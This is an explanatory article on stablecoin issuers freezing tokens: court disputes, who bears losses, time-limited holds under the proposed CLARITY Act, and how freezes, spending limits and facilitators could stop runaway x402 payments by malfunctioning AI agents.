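Circle could also compensate the victim without destroying the frozen tokens. It wrote in a footnote to its July filing that it had reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors under which some USDC could be frozen permanently. Circle would then apparently issue the same amount in new tokens to the victims.

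Circle's agreement to replace Binance's stolen USDC after a federal forfeiture order works in much the same way and covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, according to Coin Insider. Circle can therefore produce the result Wisconsin wanted, even though it cannot carry out the warrant exactly as written.

Circle may have a better reason for treating the two cases differently. A federal forfeiture order decides who owns the frozen tokens, so Circle no longer owes anyone else for them. A county seizure warrant might not settle ownership, so Circle could owe $381,000 twice if the holder later won the tokens back. Circle could ask prosecutors to obtain an order that settles ownership, which would help the victim more than a dispute about code.

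It is unclear whether the Wisconsin court has ruled on Circle's request. The GENIUS Act may not resolve such disputes, because a county warrant issued under state law would probably not meet its definition of a lawful order.

### Who bears the loss and who keeps the interest

Suppose a thief uses 1,000 stolen USDT to buy a laptop, and Tether then freezes the shop's address. If Tether destroys the tokens and reissues them to the victim of the theft, the shop has given away a laptop. If Tether releases them to the shop, the victim bears the loss. Tether loses nothing either way, because it still owes $1,000. While the address is frozen, the shop also cannot use any other USDT there, and EMM Legal warns that a business in this position may miss payments to suppliers or lenders.

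With large sums, rival claims can take years to sort out. Hindustan Times' *They Lost Their Money to Scammers* describes what happened to the $225 million from the investigation that began around 2023. Nivie Kaul lost more than $8 million to a scam and traced some of it to Turkey, where a court ordered the seizure of a wallet holding more than $100 million. The US authorities then took custody of that wallet and others.

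Kaul is now one of several hundred victims claiming a share. An online gaming company, Infiniweb Technology, says it owns the wallets and had nothing to do with the scam. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was close to a settlement, but payments could still be many months away. Reissuing the tokens to the government kept the money from the scammers but did not determine which claimants should get it.

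During a freeze, the issuer keeps the interest on the reserves. At 4% a year, the reserves behind 42.4 million USDT would have earned Tether about $520,000 in the 112 days before the North Carolina warrant. The Thai plaintiffs want Tether to pay them the interest it earned during the freeze, and New York prosecutors have a similar complaint about Circle.

Issuers gain less from the freeze itself than these complaints suggest. Tether and Circle also keep the interest on unfrozen tokens, so a freeze earns them extra only if someone would otherwise have redeemed the tokens. In the Wisconsin case, 381,000 USDC would earn about $15,000 a year, probably less than Circle has spent on lawyers. The holder can lose much more, because they can no longer exchange the tokens for dollars and use the money elsewhere.

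### A hold with an end date

An alternative is a short hold that ends unless someone justifies keeping it. The closest US equivalent is proposed in section 305 of the CLARITY Act, the wider bill on cryptocurrency markets. According to Croke Fairchild's *CLARITY* (2026), it would extend to digital assets a framework that lets banks temporarily freeze suspicious funds. An issuer or exchange could delay a transaction for up to 30 days, or up to 180 days if a government agency asked in writing.

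| What a fair hold needs | Why | What section 305 would provide |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit | The issuer has to act to keep the hold, so an ignored case ends in release | 30 days, extendable to 180 |
| A stated reason | The holder can answer a specific suspicion | The issuer must reasonably suspect unlawful activity or have a request from law enforcement |
| A reviewer | Someone other than the issuer checks whether the hold should continue | An agency, rather than a judge, can extend the hold |
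| Liability | Someone pays if the hold was a mistake or lasted too long | The issuer is protected from civil lawsuits |

Under these limits, a 30-day hold in the Thai case that began on 30 October 2025 would have ended on 29 November, almost twelve weeks before the warrant. To keep the money frozen until the warrant, HSI would have had to make a written request, which could have extended the hold to 28 April 2026. The request would have given the holders a document to challenge, with little loss to the investigators.

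The weakest part of the proposal is its liability rule, which TRM Labs' *What's Actually in CLARITY* describes as a safe harbor from civil liability. Circle asked for such a rule after the Drift theft, but fully protecting issuers leaves the loss from an honest mistake with the person whose money they froze.

A compromise would protect the issuer only if it gives a reason, releases the money on time and pays the holder the interest the issuer earned during a mistaken hold. At 4% a year, the interest on 42.4 million USDT over 30 days would be about $139,000. This would not compensate a business that failed because it could not pay its bills, so larger losses might need an insurance fund.

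Section 305 may also fit exchanges better than issuers because an exchange can delay a single withdrawal, while an issuer can only freeze a whole address.

The bill is stalled. The House passed it by 294 to 134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version by 15 to 9 in May 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Crypto's Moment In Washington*, 2026). It then failed in a Senate vote on 15 September (PYMNTS, *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC*, 2026).

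According to *Law Enforcement Provisions* from the Office of Senator Lummis, a merged Senate version kept the temporary hold and added a duty to issue replacement stablecoins under a lawful order. That duty would help the Wisconsin victim only if the bill's definition of a lawful order included state warrants.

For now, a court order can expire while the freeze continues. In the Binance case, prosecutors obtained a temporary restraining order for the stolen USDC on 12 November. Eleven days later, according to The Block, they told the court it was unclear when or whether the order would expire and asked for a new one to prevent a gap. A gap would not have released the tokens automatically, because Circle would still have had to unfreeze the addresses.

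Circle could change this without waiting for Congress, because it can replace USDC's code. The contract could store an end date for each freeze and allow transfers again after that date unless Circle renewed the freeze. Tether would find this harder, since it would have to redirect USDT to a new contract. Either company could also adopt a policy of reviewing every voluntary freeze after 30 days and releasing the address if no authority had asked in writing to keep it frozen.

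## Using a freeze to stop runaway payments between AI agents

An issuer could use the same freeze command that stops a thief to halt unwanted payments by an AI agent. Suppose an agent buys a weather report, doesn't register that it arrived, and buys it again every ten seconds. The agent's owner is asleep, and the seller has no reason to report the problem. How much a freeze would help depends on how the agent pays and who notices the problem.

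### An x402 payment, step by step

The most widely used system for agent payments on a blockchain is x402. It takes its name from the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the code had been in the web's standards since 1997 with almost no practical use until the exchange Coinbase revived it in May 2025. The specification of x402 describes a purchase in these steps:

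1. Request. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. Price. The server replies with code 402 and a list of ways to pay. Each entry gives an amount, a token, a blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit. The specification's example asks for 0.01 USDC within 60 seconds.
3. Signed authorisation. The agent's wallet signs a message permitting a transfer of that amount to that address. The message has a start time, an expiry time and a random number that makes it usable only once. The agent repeats its request with the message attached.
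4. Check. The seller normally sends the message to a facilitator, which checks the signature, the balance, the amount and the dates. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would go through.
5. Settlement. The facilitator submits the message to the USDC contract and pays the network fee. The contract moves the money.

Under x402's *Exact Scheme*, the facilitator cannot send the money anywhere else. The specification does not cover the payer's budget, so whoever builds the agent has to add a spending limit.

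### Where a freeze takes effect

In step 5, the facilitator calls `transferWithAuthorization`, a function in USDC's contract. In Circle's *FiatToken V2.2* (2023), this function fails if Circle has frozen the payer or the payee, or has paused the token.

The contract makes these checks when the payment settles, so a freeze also stops a payment the agent has already signed. The seller would usually find out before settlement, because the simulation in step 4 would fail too.

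The agent's owner can take the milder step of revoking the agent's session, the permission under which wallet software signs payments for it. This prevents new signatures, but the USDC contract doesn't check sessions, so a payment already signed can still settle until it expires. In the specification's example, a signature lasts 65 seconds. An agent that pays every ten seconds would have signed six or seven payments in that time, and most of them would have settled before the owner acted. Few ordinary x402 payments can therefore settle after a revocation, but the number grows if sellers ask for longer time limits.

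The owner can also cancel a signed payment through the USDC contract. Each cancellation needs its own signature and has to reach the blockchain before the payment does, so this is impractical against a fast loop. A frozen address can still cancel payments, but nobody can cancel one while the token is paused.

Some wallets are programs on the blockchain. When such a wallet pays in USDC, the USDC contract calls the wallet's program at settlement to check the signature. The owner can set up the program to reject a revoked key, so revoking a key stops unsettled payments as a freeze would, without Circle's help.

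A freeze is more useful when the owner has lost control of the agent. If the agent has its own copy of the private key and runs on a machine the owner can't reach, the owner has no session to revoke.

### Batched and netted payments

Settling every purchase on a blockchain is expensive when each purchase costs a fraction of a cent. In May, *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, 2026) announced a cheaper method that can settle thousands of purchases in one blockchain transaction.

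x402's *Batch Settlement* explains how it works. The agent first deposits USDC in an escrow contract, which holds the money on behalf of both sides. With each purchase it signs a voucher for the total it owes the seller so far, such as 5 cents, then 10, then 15. The seller checks the signature and delivers at once, without looking at the blockchain. Later it claims the amount on the latest voucher and has the money sent to its own address.

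Freezing the agent's address does not freeze the deposit, because the USDC is now at the escrow contract's address. The freeze only stops the agent from depositing more. By default, the software deposits five times the maximum price of one request, so an agent that pays up to 5 cents per request would have about 25 cents in escrow with each seller, enough for about five more purchases. If the owner had set the deposit at $100, the agent could make 2,000 more purchases at 5 cents each.

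Freezing the seller would block its payouts from escrow, but the agent's deposits would still succeed because they go to the escrow contract. The seller's server could go on accepting vouchers until somebody noticed that the money was not arriving, and meanwhile the agent would keep locking up its owner's USDC.

Circle's version for tiny payments is called Gateway. *How batched settlement works* says buyers deposit USDC in a shared contract and sign an authorisation for each purchase. Circle's system locks the buyer's money immediately, then periodically works out the net change in everyone's balance and applies all the changes in one transaction. If two agents owe each other $10 and $9, only $1 has to move between their balances.

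Adding a Gateway user to USDC's freeze list would not necessarily stop these payments, because the tokens are held at the Gateway contract's address. The deposit's owner can revoke an agent's authority over it, but Circle warns that this does not cancel transfers the agent has already signed. Circle's system stops accepting new requests from that agent once the revocation is final on the blockchain.

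Although the freeze in USDC's contract does not stop Gateway payments, Circle has other ways to intervene. Circle's *Gateway contract interfaces and events on EVM* describes a separate list of addresses barred from using the Gateway contract. It is unclear whether the list also blocks a payment that is waiting for the next batch, but Circle runs the system that accepts each payment, so it could presumably refuse new ones. Payments through someone else's escrow contract can continue despite both the freeze and Circle's Gateway controls, up to the amount already deposited.

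| How the agent pays | Circle freezes the agent's USDC address | Circle freezes the seller's USDC address |
|---|---|---|
| One USDC transfer per purchase | Further payments fail | Further payments fail |
| x402 escrow | New deposits fail; the seller can still claim existing ones | Deposits continue, but the seller cannot collect |
| Circle's Gateway | New deposits fail; the existing balance depends on Gateway's own controls | The seller may be able to withdraw to another address |

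### How much agents spend, and how much of it is real

Chainalysis counted more than 165 million x402 payments, worth over $50 million in total, up to September 2026, according to FintecDaily. About 138 million were on Base, a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. About 87% were between 0.01 and 10 cents. The largest category was inference, in which an agent pays for a language model to answer a question or write code.

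Like Keyrock, other sources report that nearly all agent payments are in USDC. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) gives USDC's share as 98.8% in September, and Bitcoinist's *AI Agents Move 3.3M USDC Through Solana x402 Payments* gives it as more than 99.99% for x402 alone. One reason is that x402's basic payment method on Ethereum-type networks needs a token that supports signed authorisations, which USDC does.

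It is much less certain how many of these payments bought anything. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They counted every USDC transfer that used a signed authorisation and came through a known facilitator, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. They then traced who had funded the paying addresses and where the sellers sent the money they received.

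| What the trail showed | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An address paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | About $23.9 million |
| Payer and seller belonged to one linked group | 63.8% | About $7.4 million |
| The money reached someone outside any identified group | 15.0% | About $12.8 million |

Only $187,861 of the last amount demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's public catalogue. Ling and colleagues conclude that real spending was between that figure and $20.3 million, the total of the last two rows. The range is wide because some real sellers may not be in the catalogue and because common funding does not prove that payments are fake. A wallet company, for example, may legitimately fund thousands of customers' agents from one account.

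Inflating the number of payments is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. They paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each.

The published totals are also hard to reconcile. Chainalysis's count for Base is barely higher than Ling and colleagues', although it covers three more months. Keyrock had already counted 176 million agent payments by April. The three totals presumably include different things, so they are a better guide to the market's size than to its growth.

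So there is currently little money for a runaway agent to waste. Ling and colleagues' total averages about $158,000 a day, about one millionth of the roughly $151 billion transferred daily in USDC.

### An invented example with 10,000 addresses

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company runs an AI agent at each of 10,000 addresses. A faulty update makes every agent pay $0.05 for the same data every ten seconds. Together they spend:

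10,000 × $0.05 ÷ 10 seconds = $50 a second

If Circle needs 37 minutes to stop them, slightly less than the freezes took in the Binance theft, the company loses:

$50 × 60 × 37 = $111,000

Each address has spent only $11.10 by then. Its own history shows 222 payments of 5 cents, which a busy agent might also make when it is working properly.

Freezing every payer would mean adding 10,000 addresses to Circle's list, more than twice the 4,163 that Tether froze in all of 2025. At one address a second, this would take Circle another two hours and 47 minutes. On average, half of the addresses would still be paying during that time, so the company would lose a further $250,000. Circle could shorten this with software that freezes many addresses in one transaction, but somebody would still have to check the list for mistakes.

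Now suppose all 10,000 agents buy from the same 20 suppliers. Circle can freeze the suppliers' 20 addresses instead, and every direct USDC payment to them will fail, so the agents keep their money. The same 20 freezes would not stop payments in USDT on Ethereum, because a frozen address there can still receive tokens. The company would keep losing $50 a second, and the suppliers couldn't spend the money.

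Agent payments are concentrated enough that freezing a few recipients could plausibly stop runaway payments. Ling and colleagues found that three recipients took more than half of all x402 payments on Base, and one took 65% of those on Solana. But the biggest recipients mostly collected payments from addresses linked to themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of how many suppliers genuine buyers would use.

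A supplier could also easily get around the freeze. In x402, the seller states its address each time it quotes a price. If Circle froze one address, the supplier could put a new one in its next quote, and the agents would pay it without any change to their software. Freezing 20 suppliers' addresses stops the payments only while the suppliers cooperate or fail to react.

### Telling a loop from ordinary trade

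Circle would first have to notice the problem. The agents in the example would spend $4.3 million a day, about 27 times the daily average that Ling and colleagues found for all x402 payments on Base. Anyone watching x402 would see that, but the loop would make up about 0.003% of total USDC volume.

Picking out agents is itself difficult. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents on Ethereum, reports that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer with a signed authorisation. The blockchain does not record the web request that led to the payment. Circle could look for transfers submitted by known facilitators, as Ling and colleagues did, but it would miss transfers that sellers submit themselves.

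Knowing that an agent made a payment still does not show whether anyone wanted it. Banks look for fraud by checking for unusual speed, repetition and identical amounts. Ling and colleagues argue that most such signs are useless for agent payments because a properly working agent also pays quickly, in identical small amounts, at any hour.

In November 2025, three addresses in Ling and colleagues' data made about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of one another. The researchers treat this as a deliberate campaign, but a faulty program could have produced much the same pattern, including the sudden stop when someone switched it off. An issuer that froze the addresses based on that pattern alone would have stopped payments that weren't losing anyone money.

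The owner can judge better than the issuer, since only the owner knows what the agent was supposed to buy. The seller and the facilitator can also see more than the issuer. An x402 payment message can include the web address of the item, so a facilitator could notice that one customer has bought the same page 200 times in half an hour. The blockchain shows only 200 payments to a supplier, which might have been for 200 different pages.

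### Grounds and liability

A malfunction is usually not a crime, so Circle would have to rely on its terms of service or on a request from the owner. Its published exception for threats to the USDC network would be hard to apply to a loss of $111,000.

A request from the owner is the simpler case. An owner who has the private keys can prove control of all 10,000 addresses by signing a message with each key, which a script could do in seconds. But the same script could move the remaining USDC to a safe address, which would end the loop without Circle's help. An owner therefore needs Circle mainly when someone else also has the keys, or when the owner has lost them.

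Freezing the suppliers is harder to defend. They have delivered what the agents asked for and may be entitled to keep the money. A freeze would also block payments from their other customers. If each of the 20 suppliers normally earns $10,000 a day from those customers, a one-day freeze would delay $200,000 in payments, nearly twice what the company lost in 37 minutes.

The suppliers might then sue, and the protection proposed in section 305 of the CLARITY Act would help little where nobody suspects a crime. Circle declined to take this kind of risk during the Drift theft, and it seems unlikely to take it to freeze the funds of suppliers that have done nothing wrong, unless the payer promises to cover their losses.

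### Agents that use another token or network

An agent might switch tokens after a freeze only because its software is trying to complete a purchase, not to evade the freeze as a thief would. A seller can offer several ways to pay in the same quote, so an agent whose USDC payment fails could try the next one on the list.

For now, few agents seem to have another token to switch to, given USDC's share of the market. That could change, since developers have already adapted x402 for USDT on the Tron blockchain. Stopping the payments would then require Tether to act as well.

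Switching networks is the more immediate problem. Of the 25,411 items that Ling and colleagues found in x402's catalogue, about 42% could be paid for on Solana, and almost all of those could also be paid for on Base. An agent with USDC on both networks could keep paying in USDC on Solana after Circle froze its Base address. Circle can stop this by freezing both addresses, but the blockchains may not show that they belong to the same agent, so Circle would probably need to learn that from the owner.

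### Pausing USDC for everyone

Circle could avoid having to find addresses by pausing USDC on the whole network. A single command would stop USDC payments from all 10,000 agents, whichever suppliers they used, and from everyone else on the network.

USDC's volume averages about $105 million a minute across all networks. If only 1% of that is on the agents' network, each minute of the pause would prevent $3,000 in unwanted payments and delay about $1 million in other people's payments. A very short pause could be worth it if a minute's delay costs those people less than 0.3% of the amount they are sending.

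But a short pause would not be enough, because the agents would start again as soon as it ended. The pause would have to last until someone had repaired them or frozen their addresses. A three-hour pause would prevent $540,000 in unwanted payments and delay roughly $190 million in other payments. Some of the people affected, such as borrowers with collateral at risk, would lose far more than 0.3%. A pause would not shorten the first 37 minutes either, and Circle would probably take longer to decide on one than to freeze 20 addresses.

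If Circle had a rule to pause USDC whenever agent payments passed some threshold, somebody could also trigger the pause on purpose. Anyone can create 10,000 addresses and have them pay one another. The money stays with its owner, and facilitators often cover the fees, so a saboteur would lose little more than the time it took to write the script.

Agent payments make up about one dollar in a million of USDC's volume, so a pause would do much more damage than the fault it was meant to stop. A pause might make sense if agents accounted for much of the traffic on a network and a fault were spreading between them.

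### Limits, wallets and facilitators

Controls nearer to the agent can act before the money moves, and they affect fewer other people.

| Control | Speed | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit in the wallet | Immediate; the wallet refuses to sign | One agent, seller or amount | Only agents whose owners have set a limit |
| Wallet provider stops signing | Seconds once someone notices; signed payments may still settle | One agent or all of a customer's agents | The provider's own customers, if it controls their keys |
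| Facilitator rejects payments | Seconds once it notices | One payer, seller or item | Sellers that use that facilitator |
| Issuer freezes addresses | About 40 minutes in the Binance theft | Everything in one token at each address | Any holder of the token on that network |
| Issuer pauses the token | At least as long to decide, then everyone at once | None | All holders on that network |

A spending limit works well in the invented example. If the limit is $1 a day per agent, each agent will stop after 20 payments, or a little over three minutes, and the company will lose $10,000. A shared limit of $1,000 would stop all the agents after 20 seconds. A company with many agents needs a limit on their total spending because 10,000 small limits can add up to a large loss.

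Even a company that sets no formal limit can cap its losses by keeping little money at each address. With $10 at each, the agents would run out of money after about 33 minutes, before Circle's freeze took effect, and the total loss would be $100,000. This works only if no other program refills the addresses automatically.

A limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. If it is only an instruction to the AI program, the fault that causes the loop may also make the program ignore the limit. A wallet provider that holds the key, or a wallet program on the blockchain, can enforce the limit separately. The escrow software for x402 also lets a developer cap deposits, but the developer has to write that cap.

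Spending limits will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly. An agent with a $1,000 limit would stop before it could buy all of the $1,200 worth of data it needs for an urgent job. But the owner chose the limit and can raise it, whereas a supplier frozen by Circle had no say in the freeze.

Facilitators are well placed to step in when owners set no limit. A single facilitator handled 64% of the payments on Base and 68% on Solana in Ling and colleagues' data, so one company could slow most of the market. It also has a financial reason to act, because at a quarter of a cent per payment, the fees for 1,000 payments a second would cost it more than $200,000 a day.

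However, a seller can get around a facilitator's refusal by switching to another facilitator or by submitting the signed authorisation directly to the USDC contract before it expires, and a seller that profits from the loop has a reason to do so. An issuer's freeze is harder to avoid, so it is a reasonable backstop when an agent's owner, wallet provider and facilitator have all failed to stop the loop. By then, though, a loop of tiny payments may already have spent most of what it would have spent without a freeze.

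### Circuit breakers for agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes AI agents trading inside a controlled market, which it calls an economic sandbox, and proposes automatic circuit breakers for the whole market, like those on stock exchanges. Monitoring software would look for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources.

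The system would respond in stages. At first, it might raise transaction costs or limit how often the fastest agents could act. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential agent activity. It would send the problem for analysis, and trading could resume once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Issuers have only the harsher measures in this range. USDC's contract can block an address or stop all transfers of the token, but its published code has no command to limit an address to, say, $10 an hour. It also has no way to distinguish an agent's payment from a person's, or an essential payment from a trivial one. The proposal avoids this problem by assuming a market whose operator already knows which participants are agents. On a public blockchain, facilitators and wallet providers come closest to knowing this.

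Raising transaction costs could also backfire. It would discourage an agent that compares prices, but a faulty agent may pay whatever the seller charges. Adding a 5-cent fee to each 5-cent purchase in the invented example would raise the agents' spending from $50 to $100 a second. A limit on the number of payments would work better, unless the agents had a fixed budget, which the fee would exhaust sooner.

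The proposal lists what to monitor but gives no thresholds. Thresholds would be hard to choose from today's data, since most x402 payments may be between linked addresses. If they were based on that traffic, a large volume of self-payments could pass as normal, while the first large increase in real customers could be flagged as an emergency.

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem with trading programs. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, already required brokers to check orders against preset financial limits before sending them. It later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

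European rules similarly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. Stock exchanges can also halt the whole market in response to much larger events. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes.

These rules were written for regulated brokers, and many agents have no equivalent firm between them and the market. Wallet providers and facilitators could still copy the approach. A facilitator could refuse a customer's payments after a set number of identical purchases and ask the owner to confirm they are intentional. A wallet provider could offer one button that revokes every agent's key and cancels the payments the agents have signed. Cancelling USDC payments would be slow, because the contract accepts cancellations only one payment at a time.
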